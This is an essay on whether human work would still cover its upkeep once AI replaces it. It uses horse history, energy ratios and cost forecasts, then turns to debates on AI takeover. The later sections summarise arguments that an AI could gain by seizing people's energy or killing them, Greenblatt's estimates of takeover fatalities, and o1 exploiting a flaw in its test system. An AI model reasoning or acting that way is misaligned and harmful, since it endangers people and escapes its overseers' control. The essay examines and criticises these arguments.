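The horse is the usual example of a worker whose output stopped covering its upkeep. The engines that began to replace it were much less efficient. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into useful work, while a horse on a full working day turned more than 10% of the energy in its feed into work. The engine therefore needed at least 20 times as much energy to pump the same amount of water.

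Coal mines bought the engines anyway, because the engines could burn low-grade coal that was hardly worth selling, while horses had to eat oats and hay. James Watt's later engine used about a third as much coal. It sold well in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where coal had to come by sea from Wales. Watt's firm charged these mines a third of the value of the fuel they saved, much as Restrepo's workers earn the value of the compute they save. Many coal mines kept using Newcomen's design for decades, since saving coal was worth little to them.

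The same applies to the replacement condition. A robot or chip can use far more energy than a human body and still replace the worker if electricity is cheap enough compared with food. Comparing their wattage gives the right answer only when both kinds of energy come from the same scarce resource.

Steam engines didn't put most horses out of work. Railways took over long journeys but brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them the last few miles. Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, almost 190 years after Newcomen's first engine. Cars, lorries and tractors could do the remaining jobs, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million working horses were left.

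The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960. At the peak, feeding them took roughly a quarter of American cropland. A farm horse cost around $100 a year to keep and worked about 1,000 hours, so its work had to be worth 10 cents an hour to cover its upkeep.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tractor cost $1 an hour and did the work of eight horses. Each horse would save 12.5 cents' worth of tractor time an hour, more than enough to cover its keep. If a better tractor did the work of 15 horses at the same price, each horse would save less than 7 cents an hour and no longer be worth feeding, even though it was just as strong as before.

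Real farms switched to tractors gradually, partly because early tractors could plough but couldn't easily weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who kept horses for weeding had to feed them all year, and might as well use them for ploughing too. Tractors that could do both jobs became widely available from the mid-1920s, and farmers could then get rid of the whole team. Similarly, in the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, wages hold up until machines can do the last few tasks.

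Horses also cost a lot to raise, so falling earnings affected breeding first. The average price of an American farm horse dropped from over $100 in 1910 to about $65 in 1925. Farmers bred fewer foals and often worked the horses they had for the rest of their useful lives. The number of horses took about 40 years to fall from its peak to 3 million, even though the replacement was plainly cheaper for most jobs well before then.

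The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that this wage was too low to pay for their feed. The US has nearly 7 million horses today, mostly for riding, racing and shows. Few of them earn enough to cover their upkeep, and their owners pay the rest because they like horses.

### What people have that horses didn't

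Tabarrok points out that people, unlike horses, can use new machines. This explains much of why wages rose during the last two centuries. But Trammell's argument about capital suggests that investors might stop making tools for people.

Crawford also stresses that people are customers, which raises the question of who would buy what the machines made if nobody earned a wage. Imas discussed this with Patel and concluded that demand would collapse only in the very unlikely case that the owners of AI had everything they wanted and also stopped investing. As long as they kept ordering data centres and factories, the economy could grow without most people buying anything.

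Patel raised a related problem for people who hope to earn a living by serving one another. They would spend part of their income on things that machines make, but the machines wouldn't buy those services in return. Money would keep leaving the human part of the economy, and people would need some other income to replace it.

Barnett and colleagues expect that income to come from property and government. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Many families in rich countries already own a house or a pension fund, and even small holdings could be worth a lot in a much richer economy. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They work at Mechanize,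 a company that wants to automate all jobs as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making this future sound attractive. They admit that people with almost no property could starve, but think the risk is small in rich democracies.

They are confident about those democracies because people, unlike horses, can vote. In developed countries, public social spending has grown from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today, and rich people would presumably have stopped that growth if they could.

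But governments built these programmes while they depended on workers for taxes and on citizens to fight their wars. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half the workers stopped working, but that after AGI, "we would not be missed." A strike would then threaten nobody. Imas worries that people who lived on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in power, and sees an advantage in giving them shares in companies instead.

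Property and votes can support people whose work doesn't cover their upkeep, as pensions do now, without making that work more valuable. That support lasts only while someone with enough power is willing to enforce property rights and respect elections.

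## How far the answer moves with the assumptions

Whether a person's work covers their upkeep depends on how much power the machine that replaced them would use, and estimates of that differ by a factor of thousands. One ratio combines the main inputs:

*R* = (*C* × *w*) / *P*

Here *C* is the computing speed needed to do a person's work, in units of 10^15 operations per second, *w* is the number of watts a data centre uses for each of those units, and *P* is the power needed to keep the person. The ratio *R* = *Cw*/*P* is the machine's power use divided by the person's. If *R* is 10, the machine uses ten times as much power as the person, and if *R* is below 1, it uses less.

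### Running the numbers

NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its new Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the power used by everything else on the site. NVIDIA rates each chip at 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers at top speed, so *w* is 625 watts. A machine matching Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, would therefore draw between about 6 watts and 62.5 kilowatts.

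| Operations per second | *R*, brain alone (20 watts) | *R*, whole body (100 watts) | *R*, average way of life (2,300 watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 10^15 | 31 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 10^17 | 3,125 | 625 | 27 |

The machine uses less power in four of the nine cases, and the largest ratio is more than a million times the smallest. Most of this spread comes from the brain estimate, which changes the result 10,000-fold, while the system boundary changes it 115-fold.

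Better neuroscience could narrow the range of estimates for the brain, but no experiment can settle whether to count the energy used by a worker's house. That depends on what would happen to the worker. If they would go on living in the same house on a pension, replacing them saves none of the energy that supports them, and the machine's power use is added to theirs. The 2,300 watts are the right figure only if the worker's whole way of life would end with the job.

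The comparison also depends on how many hours the machine runs. If it ran only for the 2,000 hours a year that a full-time employee works, it would use about 23% of the energy the table assumes, and the middle figure for the whole body would fall from 6.3 to 1.4.

The choice of hardware and number precision can change the result about 22-fold. The older data centre in the section on thinking uses 1,600 watts per 10^15 operations per second, while Rubin chips use 143 watts with 8-bit numbers and 71 with 4-bit numbers. Nobody knows how precise the operations would have to be. If the hardware ran at 40% of its top speed, the 625-watt figure would rise to about 1,560 watts.

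The ratio ranges from 0.00007, if every input favours the machine, to 8,000, if every input favours the person, but the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent and each input is spread evenly across its range on a logarithmic scale, their variances add, and the input with the widest range contributes the most. With the boundary and working hours fixed, that input is the brain estimate. It accounts for about 90% of the variance, so better figures for chips would hardly narrow the answer.

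Another approach is to measure the energy AI uses on real work, without relying on the brain estimate. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* explains how Zeke Hausfather, a heavy user of Claude Code, calculated the daily figures given earlier. Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. Three published methods of converting tokens into electricity put the total between about 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, with a best guess of 170, or 3.0 a day.

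The ratio is therefore about 1.3 for the whole body, 6 for the brain alone and 0.05 for the average person's way of life. Uncertainty about electricity widens the range to between 0.02 and 12, which is still far narrower than the range based on brain estimates.

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how much energy the agent uses to reread text. Hausfather assumed that rereading a token takes 10% as much energy as reading a new one, with a range of 1% to 25%. Anthropic hasn't published the true figure.

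The bigger problem is deciding how much work to count. Hausfather was still working alongside the agent, so the agent did not replace a person. Hausfather's median session used about 600 watt-hours, compared with 41 in Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), where sessions involved far fewer tokens.

### What the ratio leaves out

The brain estimates assume that software needs as many operations as the brain to do the same work. If the best available program needed 100 times as many, the ratio would be 100 times higher. A program could also need fewer, since brains didn't evolve to do bookkeeping.

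*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly AI software is improving. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. The close agreement is a little misleading, because Epoch AI measured training while Gundlach and colleagues used the price of running models. Gundlach's team looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware.

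Even if the software stays the same, operations per second are a poor measure of how much work computers can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The ratio also applies only when the AI's work is as good as the human's. If an agent succeeds at one job in five and uses as much energy on a failure as on a success, each finished job takes five times the energy of a single attempt, not counting the energy used by the person who checks for failures. The ratio can't be calculated for jobs the agent would never do acceptably, however many times it tried, which may include some of the jobs in Epoch AI's November test.

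Manufacturing probably matters less. The world uses roughly 1.4 kilowatt-hours of energy for each dollar of economic output. If data centres take a typical amount of energy per dollar to build and equip, the $50,000 spent on each H100's worth of computing represents 70 megawatt-hours. Spread over five years of constant use, that adds 1.6 kilowatts, which would double the power the older data centre needs. But much of the price of a chip is profit, so the true figure may be much lower. Counting the food a person eats while growing up also raises the energy their body uses per hour of work by about half, which partly offsets the effect of manufacturing on the comparison.

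### From ratios to dates

If machines use *G* times too much power to match people, and their efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, the gap closes in

*t* = ln *G* / ln *g*

years. The table gives the result at three rates. Chips alone improve by about 40% a year. Adding a threefold yearly gain from software makes 4.2-fold, if those gains save energy in proportion. The last column uses Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall in price.

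| Gap to close | 1.4-fold a year | 4.2-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 (whole body, middle brain estimate) | 5.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 625 (whole body, high estimate) | 19 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3,125 (brain alone, high estimate) | 24 years | 5.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 41 years | 9.6 years | 5.4 years |

A tenfold error in the ratio moves the date by nearly seven years at the slowest rate of improvement but by less than one at the fastest. The full 10,000-fold disagreement about the brain moves it by 27 years at the slowest rate and by under four at the fastest. The rate of improvement therefore matters at least as much to the date as the size of today's gap.

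The 13-fold rate is a poor choice for projecting energy use, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. By the earlier estimate, an H100's worth of computing costs $1.30 an hour, including 16 cents for power, so free electricity would lower the cost by only 12%. Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink, which saves no energy.

Energy per answer can still fall very fast. Google reported that electricity use for its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026). That is faster than the price trend. But the median prompt isn't a fixed task, so the figure could have fallen because people asked easier questions or because Google sent more of them to a smaller model. One exceptional year is also weak evidence about the next ten.

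The evidence for chips covers a longer period. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year.

The recent rate of progress in chips' energy efficiency depends heavily on the numerical precision we use to compare them. With each chip at the lowest precision it supports, the B300 from 2025 needs about a quarter as much energy per operation as the H100 from 2022, so efficiency improved by about 56% a year. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, it improved by only about 26% in total, or 8% a year. Lower precision is a real energy saving when models work just as well with it, but chipmakers can't keep halving the number of bits after reaching four.

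Physics may also end the trend before it closes a large gap. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives about a 50% chance that CMOS, the standard chip technology, will reach its limit between 6 × 10^13 and 1.5 × 10^15 operations per joule. The B300 performs 1.8 × 10^12, so that limit would allow a 33- to 830-fold improvement. At 40% a year, chips would reach it in 10 to 20 years. The 41 years in the table are therefore too optimistic for ordinary chips, which would probably reach their limit with most of a millionfold gap still open. Software or a new kind of hardware would have to close the rest, and nobody knows what a superintelligence might invent.

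Software gains could also slow. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that models below some size may not be good general agents. Much of the saving so far comes from training small models to imitate large ones. These models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, so the falling price of a given benchmark score may exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become.

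### How well people have forecast costs

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters misjudging a cost trend. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues looked at nine teams' 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a drop of 23%, while costs dropped by 80%, so the projected cost for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost.

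The modellers called these numbers projections rather than forecasts, but the numbers were used in advice on climate policy. They were so high partly because many models included a floor below which costs could never fall. Solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and leave them out.

They recommend a simpler method based on Wright's law, under which cost depends on how much of something people have ever made:

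cost = *A* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. At 20% per doubling, ten doublings lower the cost by 89%. A 2010 forecast of solar costs in 2020 that used this law came far closer to the actual costs than any of the large models did.

A success like that could be luck, so researchers have also tested such methods by picking a past date, forecasting from only what was known then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Way and colleagues report about 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

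*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) explains how to work out the expected error in advance. In the simplest version, the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. A forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* years of data, then has a standard error of

σ × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Errors in a price forecast come from future shocks and from estimating the trend with limited data. The second source of error grows faster as the forecast period lengthens. Epoch AI's price series for AI covers only about three and a half years. If shocks were equally large, a five-year forecast from this record would have an error 44% larger than one based on 30 years of data, and a 20-year forecast would have twice the error. AI prices probably also have larger shocks than most.

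Experts don't seem to forecast technology costs better than trend lines do. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* describes a study by Jing Meng and colleagues that compared forecasts from experts and from four statistical models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods' central forecasts were too high for five of the six. The researchers warn against generalizing from so few technologies, especially since energy technologies tend to rise and fall together.

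Forecasters have only partly corrected this bias. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies with more than 150 scenarios for solar power, wind power and batteries. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to current costs, and the projected investment cost of large American solar farms was 30% higher than the current one.

These studies mostly cover technologies that were already known to be improving, so they don't show that technology always gets cheaper faster than people expect. Way and colleagues point out that the vast majority of technologies show no long-run fall in cost. Fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, capturing carbon dioxide for use in oil fields hasn't become cheaper in 50 years, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Someone forecasting the cost of humanoid robots has to decide whether it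 will fall, as it has for solar panels, or rise, as it has for nuclear power. Mass production makes a fall more likely, but there isn't yet much of a trend to check.

The choice of model matters even for technologies that are improving. *The structure of technological learning* studied equipment for making hydrogen from water and found that several reasonable versions of Wright's law gave substantially different costs, even with the same learning rate. The versions differed, for example, in whether production in other countries lowers a factory's costs. For AI, Wright's law would also make the date depend on how much hardware people build, so a ban on new data centres would delay progress, an effect that a simple yearly rate leaves out.

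Estimates of AI's energy use have also tended to be too high. A widely repeated early figure for a ChatGPT query was about ten times the current estimate. Global Footprint Network attributes most of the gap to outdated assumptions about the chips, the type of model and how efficiently companies process many queries together. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* finds that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high, and puts the median query at 0.31 watt-hours. Stiefel and Coggan's equation gave an overestimate by a much larger factor.

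The opposite mistake is to apply the figure for a short query to an agent. At the usual rates for chatbots, Hausfather's 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, but the best estimate of their actual use is more than 500 times that. Both mistakes use a figure for one kind of system or task to describe another.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the cost of electricity, ordinary computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did. A forecaster who assumed that AI prices would follow even the fastest of these declines would therefore have overestimated how much AI would cost.

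### Conclusions that hold across the range

Some results hold for any reasonable choice of inputs. Even if the earlier estimate of a chatbot's energy use were ten times too low, the chatbot would still use less energy than a writer's brain to produce a page of ordinary text, provided nobody spent long checking the page. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Using that figure doesn't change the result either.

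The machine's advantage in turning sunlight on a piece of land into mechanical work is just as secure. The machine did 93 times as much work as a person eating maize. If people ate food made by bacteria and the machine's gears wasted half its energy, it would still do more than 20 times as much work as a person.

Byrnes's point that electricity would cost less than wages in rich countries also holds. Even on the high brain estimate, a machine built from Rubin chips would use $6.25 of electricity an hour.

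The full cost of the machine is less certain. At $1.30 an hour for each 10^15 operations per second, a machine that matched a brain would cost about a cent an hour on Carlsmith's low estimate of the brain's computation and $130 on his high one. It would be cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker only if the brain does less than about 2.3 × 10^16 operations per second, which is within his range.

But this uncertainty shifts the date when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker by only a few years. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If the machine's whole cost fell in step, it would go from $130 to $30 an hour in three to five years, provided someone had written the software. At the central rate, the machine would undercut even a worker paid $3 an hour in about nine and a half years. Only Carlsmith's unlikely figure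 of 10^21 operations per second would delay that date by decades.

Other conclusions depend on a single choice. Whether a programmer or an AI agent uses less energy depends on where the system boundary is drawn, and whether a person or a humanoid robot is more efficient depends on whether energy or land is scarce.

The same choice determines how long a person's output alone would justify feeding them. The worker in the last section, whose replacement needed 10^16 operations per second, saved about 36 times as much power as their body used. If machines became 40% more efficient each year, that margin would last nearly 11 years, or two and a half with software gains included. If land were the scarce resource, the margin would start out much smaller, and better chips alone would eliminate it in less than two years.

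## Whether people who are no longer useful would be removed

If machines became so efficient that nobody's work covered their upkeep, people could lose their jobs, their power over how society runs, or the resources they live on. The first two losses need not lead to the third, though writers often treat all three as one event. Pensioners have no jobs, yet the blog post *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* calls them the most powerful group in every Western country. A well-kept pet has no job or power, but it gets fed. IEA-USP's *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, a talk from a Brazilian research institute, argues that people in that position would be unfree even if the machines were kind. They would still be alive, unlike people who had lost their food, land and energy.

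### Taking instead of trading

Ricardo's law implies that an AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better at everything. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong shows why it might gain far more by taking what they have. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

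Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person spends 10,000 joules on a meal that would otherwise have taken 20,000, and the AI spends 10 joules to get a video that would otherwise have taken 20, so both are better off. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person used to make one. It saves 10 joules by trading, but would gain 10,000 by taking the person's energy.

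Armstrong then imagines that the person can make 100 videos a day and that the universe will last only one day. The AI could make 50,000 videos with that day's energy, so Armstrong concludes that it would try to seize the energy even with only a one in 50,000 chance of success.

That figure is right only if the AI loses a single video when an attempt fails. If failure ended the day's trade, the AI would lose 100 savings of 10 joules each, or 1,000 joules, against a possible gain of a million joules. It would then need a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Armstrong adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if the universe lasted longer, but this also depends on what it would lose by failing. If failure ended trade for good, the possible loss would grow in proportion to the possible gain, and the AI would still need a one-in-1,000 chance.

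Punishment raises the required odds of success much more. If the AI had a million joules a day of its own and would lose all of it by failing, it would need about a 50% chance of success. With nine million joules a day to lose, it would need 90%. An AI that people could still shut down would therefore have a good reason to keep trading.

Armstrong uses similar reasoning to explain why strong countries seldom invade weak ones. Much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over intact. Also, almost no country is better than another at everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at everything and have no use for them.

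Seizing resources could still have serious drawbacks for an AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big* pointed out that people would fight back, that laws might protect them, and that other AIs might distrust one that killed its neighbours. Another replied that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could kill everyone before anybody could respond. The first commenter expected society to have developed defences by then. They mainly disagree about how far ahead of everyone else a single AI could get, which nobody can work out by comparing how much energy humans and AIs need to produce the same goods.

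### Sparing a little sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky replies by imagining an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all its light. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a hole. Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², and sunlight at Earth's distance *d* spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so the share of sunlight that reaches Earth is

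π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, or less than half a billionth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

Feeding people would take far less energy than lighting the whole planet. Yudkowsky notes that 8 billion bodies at 100 watts each need only 800 gigawatts. The table converts each option into an equivalent amount of Arnault's money, using the earlier figure of 285 square metres of maize per person.

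| What the AI gives up | Watts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^−10 | $77 |
| Enough sunlight to grow maize for everyone | 4 × 10^14 | 10^−12 | 17 cents |
| The energy in everyone's food | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^−15 | 0.04 cents |

The last two options would mean keeping people in shelters, since the rest of the planet would freeze. Even so, given the table, it is hard to argue that people would take too much energy to support, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue that. He uses the 800 gigawatts to show that an AI that cared about people could support them even in a small solar system, and that an AI that didn't care would have no reason to spend even 0.04 cents.

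He also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more profitable one, and that training AIs on harder problems makes them more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program to get a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret. This is good evidence that training produces persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy. But if many AIs existed, only one would need to be that ambitious.

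Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given large sums to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. A third replied that Arnault chose the causes, and that people would have to compete with everything else an AI might care about. But people would be asking to keep what they already have, and someone who wouldn't give a stranger $77 might still refuse to kill a stranger for $77. This would protect people only if the AI also saw a difference between refusing to give and killing.

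### Whether slight concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why an AI indifferent to people wouldn't ignore them. It could burn living things for fuel as well as use sunlight. Soares recalls that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them could be easier than guarding against a rival.

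The fuel would matter only early on. The Sun gives off more energy in half a millisecond than the whole Earth receives as sunlight in ten days, so an AI with a Dyson shell would hardly notice that amount. The danger of a rival is a better reason to remove people, although a commenter replied that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's food.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered Soares by estimating that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources from killing everyone. Most of that gain comes from saving time, since keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion into space by about a month, which is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

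Because sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even very slight concern could save them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment and helping animals they will never see. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, so he thinks it quite plausible that an AI would have some concern for the civilization that built it.

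Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. The AI might also care about something similar to people and build an improved version of us. Similarly, humans who set out to preserve a forest might decide to end its animals' suffering too, and leave a forest that its present inhabitants wouldn't recognize. This is a serious objection to Christiano's estimate, because a trillionth of an AI's resources would save us only if the AI spent it on the people who already exist.

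In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, have already seized effectively all power. He gives an 85% chance that these AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. They might care a little about people themselves, or expect a reward from someone who did, such as aliens they met later.

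Greenblatt sees about a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month. Rival AIs might be racing one another, so any AI that slowed down to protect people would lose a lot. An AI might also never get around to such a minor goal, as human organizations often don't. Multiplying the 85% chance that slight concern exists by the 80% chance that it suffices gives roughly a 70% chance of both.

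People could also die in the takeover itself, and an AI might actively want to harm them. Allowing for all this, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt presents these figures as rough guesses, and they depend heavily on the 85% chance given to the AIs caring at least slightly about people. A reader of the notes put that chance at only 10% to 15%, because developers who had managed to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. If 15% is used instead of 85%, the chance that slight concern would save people falls from about 70% to 12%.

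John Clark Levin (2026) doubts the middle of Greenblatt's range. Levin expects people to fight back rather than die passively as industry expands around them, so a takeover would probably end in either few deaths or extinction.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their resources even if no AI seized those resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they can't function without people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

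AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that relied on human officials and soldiers might fall behind its enemies. Each replacement could make sense to whoever made it, and every AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil doesn't need productive taxpayers and can ignore them. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed educated workers, and investing in them helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. *The Intelligence Curse* also makes the comparison to oil states, and predicts that powerful people will lose their reason to invest in everyone else.

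Governments today need their citizens' taxes. If AI companies paid the taxes instead, government payments funded by those taxes would replace citizens' lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that hardly needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute loss. In a relative loss, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks, as in Restrepo's model of wages. That share could become very small without anyone going hungry. In the economy Shulman describes, with a million watts per person, people could lose more than 99% of the energy and still use as much as they do now. The loss becomes absolute if AIs outbid people for land and energy, or if companies stop making what people need because selling to machines pays better.

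### Nothing left to sell

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen reach the bleaker conclusion that machines would eventually destroy all biological life. Roman Yen summarizes part of their argument in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*. Machines and living things need different surroundings. Yen writes that carbon compounds, which living things are made of, generally react between −100 and 500 °C, while silicon compounds react between 500 and 3,000 °C, which is too hot for anything alive. People also need oxygen and water, which make machines rust. Somebody would therefore have to keep the two environments apart forever, and only the machines would be strong enough to do it.

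Landry argues that the machines would maintain the barrier only if people had something to offer in return, and that everything people sell comes down to physical labour, intelligence or reproduction. Robots would be stronger than people, computers would think better, and machines would reproduce in factories where people couldn't survive. The machines would then have nothing to gain from trade and would stop maintaining the barrier.

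Landry's claim about labour closely resembles premise 5 of the replacement view, and it could well become true. The claim about the barrier is much less convincing. Yen writes that a single pinhole would be enough to destroy all life, but people already live near steelworks and chip factories, and engineers repair leaks. A reader also objected that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, since an AI that cared about people would protect them without payment.

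*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out Landry and Ellen's answer to that objection, an argument they call substrate needs convergence. They argue that even an AI that started out caring about people would change. It would have to repair and replace its own parts, and it couldn't foresee every effect of doing so. Some new parts or programs would happen to be better at spreading, and over time these would crowd out the ones that still served the original goal. The process resembles cancer, in which a few cells escape the immune system and multiply, harming the body.

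Most of the argument is plausible, but it depends on the claim that no system could ever have enough control to stop this drift. Ellen agrees that this is the main point in dispute. The summary refers to other work for the proof, and when a reader asked for a link, Ellen replied that people would first have to spend a lot of time understanding the argument. Another reader pointed out that people, though flawed, run some systems with very few failures, so small errors don't have to build up into large ones. An AI could also compare many copies of its software and delete any that had changed, which evolution can't do. That wouldn't catch every fault in its hardware, but it weakens the comparison with cancer. A proof that control must eventually fail would also matter little in practice if the failure took a billion years.

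### Living without wages

The best reason to expect people to survive the loss of their jobs is that many already live on something other than wages. Barnett and colleagues, who expect property and government payments to replace wages, support this with the history of child labour. Farm children once started work as young as five because their families couldn't afford to let them play. As machines made families richer, children stopped working and went to school, and they were much better off even though they produced less.

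But children had parents who loved them and whose own incomes were rising. The example shows that people can do well without being useful if someone with resources wants them to, but it leaves open whether such a person would exist once nobody could earn a living.

Qatar, their other comparison, is a better test, because its government relies largely on oil and gas revenue and still looks after its citizens. That counts against the idea that a government always neglects people it doesn't need. But the citizens live well because the law entitles them to a share of the country's wealth, and because the migrants who do most of the work, and whose place AIs take in the comparison, have no power to change the law.

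People's wealth would also have to keep up with the price of necessities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and AIs each start with half of all wealth and earn 10% a year on it. People spend half of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the AIs reinvest everything. After 50 years people are 11 times as rich, but the AIs are 117 times as rich and own 91% of the total. If most prices have stayed the same, people live in luxury. But if the price of land has risen as fast as the AIs' wealth, everything people own buys only a tenth as much land as before, and food is very expensive. People who had kept enough farmland of their own would be safe from this, as long as nobody could take it.

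Money would probably remain useful. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that prices carry information between people or companies that trade, so money would disappear only if a single AI planned the whole economy. In that case, shares and savings would buy only what the AI chose to provide.

Barnett and colleagues' case therefore assumes that people, or governments that answer to them, still control the courts, the police and the army after machines do all the work, and that the AIs obey the law even when they could gain by breaking it. Pensioners can rely on similar conditions today because the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves, as do the soldiers and police. An army of robots would have no such reason to protect pensions, so its loyalty would depend on how its makers had trained it and on who gave the orders.
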